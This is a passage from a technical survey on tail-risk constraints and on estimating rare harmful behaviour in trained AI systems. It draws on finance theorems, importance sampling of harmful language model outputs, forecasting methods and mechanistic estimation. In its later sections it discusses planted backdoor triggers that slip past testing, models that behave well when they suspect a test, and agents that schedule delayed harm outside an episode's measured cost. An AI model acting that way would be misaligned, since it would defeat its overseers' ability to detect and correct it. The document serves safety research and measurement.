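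For a trader who can buy only a stock and a risk-free bond, this becomes a limit on the size of the stock position. With a zero interest rate, an expected return μ, a volatility σ and a window of length Δ, the largest permitted holding for an expected-shortfall limit on the worst 1% is

R / (2.665 σ√Δ − μΔ).

In the paper's numerical example, μ is 15%, σ is 25% and Δ is 30 trading days. If R equals the trader's starting capital, the trader can hold stock worth up to about 4.7 times that capital. This generous limit still blocks the two-level payoff, because producing that payoff by trading the stock would require an enormous position whenever the price, shortly before the end, was close to the level that separates gain from disaster.

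The constraint restrains the trader if the stock's Sharpe ratio is below 2.665/√Δ. In this example, that threshold is about 7.7 and the stock's ratio is 0.6. The condition does not depend on R, so to make the constraint work, the manager must choose a short enough window and a small enough tail. The size of R then determines how much damage the trader can do, because a trader who is already losing money takes the largest position allowed. In one example, a risk-averse manager would have been better off with no trading once R exceeded about 130% of the starting capital.

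Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar reversal for ordinary risk-averse investors. Basak and Shapiro's value-at-risk constraint can increase risk-taking in bad conditions, but Cuoco, He and Isaenko found that the same constraint can reduce risk-taking in all conditions when it applies continuously.

The protection disappears if the trader can also buy and sell options. A single contract can then provide the two-level payoff that otherwise requires a series of large stock positions. The contract meets the shortfall limit comfortably on the day of purchase. If the market moves and the position approaches the limit, the trader replaces it with another contract that meets the limit and offers the same expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a finite number of replacements is enough. They suggest applying a concave-utility limit at every moment instead, or using stress tests,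 which calculate the loss in specified bad scenarios.

### Neural networks that hedge

In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) looked for behaviour in trained neural networks similar to that of the theoretical traders in these theorems. Each network hedged the sale of an option that gave the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price 63 trading days later. It adjusted its shareholding daily and learned from 400,000 simulated price histories to minimise the CVaR of its final loss. The standard solution, delta hedging, holds shares in proportion to how strongly the option's price responds to the share price. François and colleagues measured how far each network departed from delta hedging and how much the departure earned.

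| Tail used in training | Rank correlation with delta hedging | Average profit from the departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 99% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| Worst 50% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| Worst 15% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Worst 5% | 0.97 | −0.37 |

The networks trained on wide tails did little hedging and instead speculated on the share price. Their average profit was large compared with the option's price of 3.16, but they also risked extreme losses. CVaR over a wide tail includes many ordinary outcomes, whose gains offset the rare losses. Networks trained on the worst 15% of outcomes or less hedged properly, which slightly reduced their average profit.

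*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) looked for such speculation in networks that could also trade options, and found none when training used the worst 5% of outcomes. Access to options therefore does not lead every trained system to exploit a tail measure. However, these networks were trained only to reduce risk, with no separate reward for profit that could make a rare large loss worthwhile.

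### What carries over to a trained system

None of this work imposes a cost constraint on a robot or a language model, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

A system trained to maximise reward under a CVaR constraint resembles the trader with limited liability in that harm affects its training only through the constraint. Every unit of cost above the quantile carries the same penalty, λ/α. A cost of 10,000 in one episode in 10,000 therefore gives the same penalised reward as a cost of 1,000,000 in one episode in a million, if both bring the same average reward.

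The system usually lacks the trader's reason to prefer the rarer event. If a violation brings v units of reward per unit of cost, a violation with the highest permitted cost, αL/p, adds αLv to the average reward, whatever its probability p. The system therefore gains more from rarer violations only if v is higher in rarer situations, as m is in the market. Ordinary training neither ensures this nor rules it out.

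The theorem does not apply when the cost of an episode is capped. Suppose no episode can cost more than 10,000, with α at 1% and L at 100 as before. The highest permitted cost reaches the cap when p is 1 in 10,000. Making the event even rarer cannot increase the harm, and it reduces the reward from violations unless v rises at least as fast as p falls. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) gives some support from finance. It models a company that cares only about its surplus and can do no worse than complete default, and finds that a risk constraint generally restricts the company's risk-taking and makes complete default less likely.

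Sometimes the harm itself is capped, as with a delivery robot whose weak motor limits the damage it can do in a collision. A cost model that scores every response between 0 and 1 caps only the score, so once a response scores 1, making it more harmful adds nothing to the measured cost. Like the trader who has already lost job and reputation, the system then faces no further penalty for doing more harm, and a tail constraint on the scores cannot correct this.

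The results on dynamic constraints also suggest caution about limits on individual steps. Such limits work for the stock trader because a disaster requires a series of large positions, and the manager can measure each one at the time. An AI agent that schedules a program to run later under a rare condition is closer to the trader who buys an option. The scheduling step adds no safety cost when the agent takes it, and if the episode ends before the condition arises, the episode's cost never includes the harm.

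## Whether rare violations can be measured

A limit on harm changes a system only if someone can detect violations. The bounds on triggered harm concern true averages and probabilities, which a developer must estimate from a finite number of tests. The rarer a violation is, the more tests it takes to observe one.

### Counting violations

Suppose each episode has an independent probability v of a violation. The probability that n tests contain none is (1 − v)^n, or about e^(−nv). This falls to 5% when nv is about 3. If n tests turn up no violations, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

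v ≤ 3/n.

Three hundred clean tests put the rate below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

Measuring a violation rate takes more tests than ruling one out. If the rate is v, the number of violations in n tests averages nv, with a standard deviation of about √(nv), so the relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(nv). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 violations, or 100 million tests if the rate is one in a million. Canary reduces this noise by using every episode that has a cost, but that helps little when only triggered episodes have a cost.

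Tests that find no violations put an upper bound on how often violations occur, but not on how severe they are. To bound the average cost, the developer also needs a maximum cost per episode, M. If all n test episodes have zero cost, then with 95% confidence the true average cost is at most 3M/n, and the average over the worst fraction α of episodes is at most 3M/(αn). The table applies these formulas with every limit set to 10 and both α and ε set to 1%.

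| Constraint | Clean tests needed if M is 1,000 | Clean tests needed with no cap on cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 300 | no number is enough |
| Chance | 300 | 300 |
| CVaR | 30,000 | no number is enough |
| Almost-sure | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Per-context | 300 in each context | no number is enough |

The constraints that allow less triggered harm are generally harder to verify. Testing can refute an almost-sure constraint but never establish it.

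Testing each context separately takes few tests if the developer suspects a particular trigger, because every test then contains it. Covering many contexts takes far more. For the 95% confidence to cover 1,000 contexts at once, each needs about 990 tests without a violation, or nearly a million in total.

All these figures assume that test episodes come from the same distribution as episodes in use. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) state the assumption and call it trivial in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, which derives safety certificates from sampled runs.

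### The sample cost of learning under a chance constraint

A developer who is still training a system has to check many candidate policies, and testing each one separately would multiply the cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, avoid this by testing the environment instead of the policies. Their method

1. uses a simulator to draw the next state many times for each combination of state and action;
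2. collects all the transition probabilities that fit these samples reasonably well, including some that give weight to next states that never came up;
3. tracks the remaining cost budget and calculates, for any policy, the highest probability of overspending that these transition probabilities allow;
4. picks the policy with the best estimated reward among those whose calculated probability is low enough.

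The same samples serve for every policy. With S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is roughly

SA × [ 1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²) ],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor and g is the acceptable loss of reward. The safety margin m enters because Lu and Yi compare their policy's reward with that of the best policy whose violation probability is at least m below the limit. (The policy they return must still meet the original constraint.) With 100 states, 4 actions, γ at 0.99, g at 0.5 and m at 0.5%, each term comes to 1.6 billion. Reducing the margin to 0.05% raises the safety term to 160 billion.

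Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. That worst case covers all violation limits, so the proof does not show that a very small limit needs 1/m² samples. The counting argument suggests that closer to 1/m samples might be enough for such a limit, because the frequency of a rare event varies less in absolute terms.

The reward term is the same as for learning with no constraint. Lu and Yi conclude that chance constraints are harder to optimise but do not necessarily require more data. Their guarantee assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states and that a planner can solve the optimisation in step 4, which may be intractable.

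If the trigger is one of the S states, its rarity does not appear in the formula, because the simulator can start in that state on demand. The guarantee does not cover a trigger that is missing from the simulator.

### Rare answers to a known prompt

A language model samples its words at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. They first took one response from each of five safety-trained models, choosing the most probable token at every step. They then sampled 10,000 responses to each request and had another model judge them. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

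| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare errors by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to produce harm on about 63% of requests. The judge seems to have erred less often than that on Olmo-3-7B's refusals, since an error rate of two in 100,000 would account for the model's entire 17.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes.

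Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. This method draws responses from a second model, the proposal, which produces the rare outcome more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let x₁ to x_k be k responses from the proposal to a prompt c, and let h be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × the sum over i of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c),

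where p is a response's probability under the model being tested and q is its probability under the proposal. The proposal in this case is a modified copy of the tested model that gives harmful responses more readily.

Suppose the tested model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal once in 10. If every harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal, each one gets a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 responses from the proposal contains about 50 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the tested model would probably contain no harmful responses.

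In this example, direct sampling would need over 500,000 responses for the same accuracy, about a thousand times as many. In the experiments, the number of responses needed fell by a factor of 10 to 20. Real proposals raise the probability of some harmful responses much more than others, and the uneven weights make the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the proposal that seemed likely to give the least noise.

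They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, excluding requests whose samples contained no harmful responses. Even this benchmark is imprecise, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Some estimates, such as five in a trillion, are far too small to confirm by direct counting.

The proposal must also cover every way the model fails. Suppose the proposal makes one kind of harmful response common but leaves another at one in a million. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss the second kind, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. The formula is correct on average only because an occasional sample would contain such a response and receive a huge weight.

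An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of harm rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful rewording.

Other researchers have since tried to reduce the number of samples further. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post from May 2026, describes a method that also uses models between the original and the altered copy. It was tested on prompts with which Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 attempts, and the task was to identify those with which it complied at least once in 100,000. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling. This shows that it can rank prompts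 by risk, which is easier than estimating each probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a method that trains the proposal for a given agent and input, and needs no initial examples of the rare event.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Developers also want to know about prompts they haven't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a harmful response. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, and they found that the rise is often regular.

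They convert each probability P to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. In the tail they assume a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

If P is 10^(−z), each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies z by the same fraction, which is two-thirds in this made-up example.

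| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts would know the first two rows and forecast the others.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on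 average.

A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. In forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, the tail method was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the simpler method by a factor of thousands.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because a model can calculate this probability in a single pass. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

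The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, while a widely used model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that adversaries do not adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, using 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close. However, the random split put versions of the same request in both groups, so this was an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

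### Smooth tails and planted triggers

The forecasts assume that the worst prompts in use continue the pattern of the worst prompts in testing. A planted trigger breaks this assumption. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 20,000 and always produces a harmful response, while all other prompts follow the pattern in the table. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of missing the trigger. The developer would then forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 60 chance of producing harm. In fact, about five of those 100,000 prompts would contain the trigger and produce harm.

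The error would be larger for a model that was otherwise safer. If the forecast based on ordinary prompts were a worst probability of one in a million, it would be too low by a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyse this failure by breaking the forecast error into parts:

error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

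The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few extreme scores. It is positive on average for almost any practical settings, so forecasts tend to be too cautious. The curvature term reflects how far the tail departs from a straight line. The occupancy term matters when a rare type of failure occurs in use but not in the tests, and it can turn a cautious forecast into a dangerous underestimate.

Two experiments tested the forecasts on deliberately planted failures. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret from prompts that were mostly of moderate difficulty, with a few much stronger attacks mixed in. In an illustrative case, the forecast score for the worst prompt was −0.04, equivalent to a 35% chance of leaking the password, while the true score was 2.6, equivalent to 93%. In the other experiment, an agent crossed a grid in which 0.15% of layouts were full of traps. A test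 set would contain 0.15 of these layouts on average, while the larger deployment set would contain about three.

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the models to make their tails easier to forecast. This training alone often raised the risk on many inputs, because a tail can become more regular by becoming worse, so they blocked updates that would raise the risk on any input. The squared forecast error then fell about 60-fold in the password game and 14-fold in the grid, and the worst failures became less severe. Ordinary training to reduce risk lowered the grid error by about as much, 15-fold.

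The trained model kept its advantage on passwords that were not in its training data, but that data contained the same kinds of attacks and trap layouts as the tests. Someone who plants a backdoor has no reason to supply examples of it, so the training would have no examples of the rare episodes in which it is triggered.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Its researchers consider a model, a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a distribution of inputs. They ask how likely a red team's search process is to produce a catastrophic input, rather than asking the red team (people or programs that search for failures) to find one. That probability can be far too small for any search to succeed.

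The proposed way to estimate the probability of a rare violation is to study the model's internal workings. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which can be calculated without finding an input that triggers the alarm.

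A planted trigger can make this estimate badly wrong. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and switches on all 20 features together, the true probability is at least one in a million, but each feature's own rate hardly changes. The method would have to detect the connection between the features in the network's weights, which is why the Center wants estimates based on the network's structure as well as separate rates.

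This could matter especially for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The Center argues that even a very careful model of this kind would sometimes mistake real use for a test, or a test for real use. Its probability of catastrophe on test inputs would then be higher than a harmless model's, though perhaps too low for sampling to reveal. The argument depends on a reliable detector, which the Center's researchers say they do not yet know how to build.

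The first experiments had mixed results. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often randomly drawn inputs would make small language models produce a particular rare output. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research, methods based on the models' internal activations did better than plain sampling, but the Center reported that they had not outperformed importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same benchmark but searches among activations instead of texts. It also scores estimates with a loss that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, as a developer worried about safety would.

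The Center then turned to simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) with random Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs, without running the network on any input. It describes the distribution with cumulants, which are the mean, the covariances and higher-order numbers that measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

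Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide networks with polynomial activation functions and n neurons per layer, the algorithm can be about n times faster than sampling when the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The new algorithm's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%. For computation equal to 10,000 samples, that is a probability of one in a million.

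A developer could also train a network on such estimates. Because they are calculated from the weights, they could include a rare disaster that never appears in a batch and so has no effect on ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way as a demonstration, but the method did not outperform ordinary training.

These results do not yet apply to trained networks, because the algorithm relies on activations being close to Gaussian and training can make particular higher-order departures from Gaussian important. A backdoor is one example, since someone has arranged the weights to respond to a specific pattern. The Center is working on extending the algorithm to trained networks and expects this to be much harder.

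### Failures that an adversary looks for

Importance sampling estimates how likely a model is to produce a rare output on a known input. A developer can use this rate to decide how many times an attacker may repeat the same prompt. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 30,000.

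When a violation depends on a rare input, an attacker can put that trigger in every prompt, so the developer cannot use the trigger's frequency in testing to estimate how many attempts an attack will take. That number depends more on what the attacker knows.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, suggest a way to measure that knowledge. Imagine writing a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit. Let ε now stand for the probability that this random program outputs an input on which the agent does something dangerous. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k). If that program produces a dangerous input, its probability is part of ε, so 2^(−k) cannot be larger than ε. This gives

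k ≥ log₂(1/ε).

Anyone who can reliably produce failures that occur with probability ε must therefore have about log₂(1/ε) bits of information about where to find them. That is about 10 bits for one in 1,000, 20 bits for one in a million and 40 bits for one in a trillion.

If failures become a million times rarer, a tester who doesn't know the trigger needs about a million times as many tests, but an attacker needs only 20 more bits of information, the amount in a little over four random letters. An attacker who knows nothing about the trigger faces the same search as the tester, but one who planted it already has this information. People can set off some triggers without searching for them, such as the requests for code-formatted answers that cause conditional misalignment.

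Franco and Gershenson offer this as a basis for discussion and prove no theorems about it. The exact number of bits depends on the programming language, and nobody can compute ε. A developer can run many programs and add up the probabilities of those that output dangerous inputs. If the sum passes a chosen limit, the agent is unsafe by this measure. A sum below the limit does not prove that the agent is safe, because programs that are still running may yet output a dangerous input.

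They prove a limit on testers who can only observe an agent's choices. In their model, the agent's memory holds L numbers between 0 and B. To be right about every possible agent, a tester may have to check (B + 1)^L + L − 1 different memory contents. For a memory of ten single digits, that is just over ten billion. The proof uses an agent designed to pass through every possible memory state and to be dangerous in one of them. Ordinary agents may therefore be much easier to check.

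Once somebody publishes a trigger, other attackers can copy it without searching for it themselves, and they cause harm at the rate found in triggered episodes.
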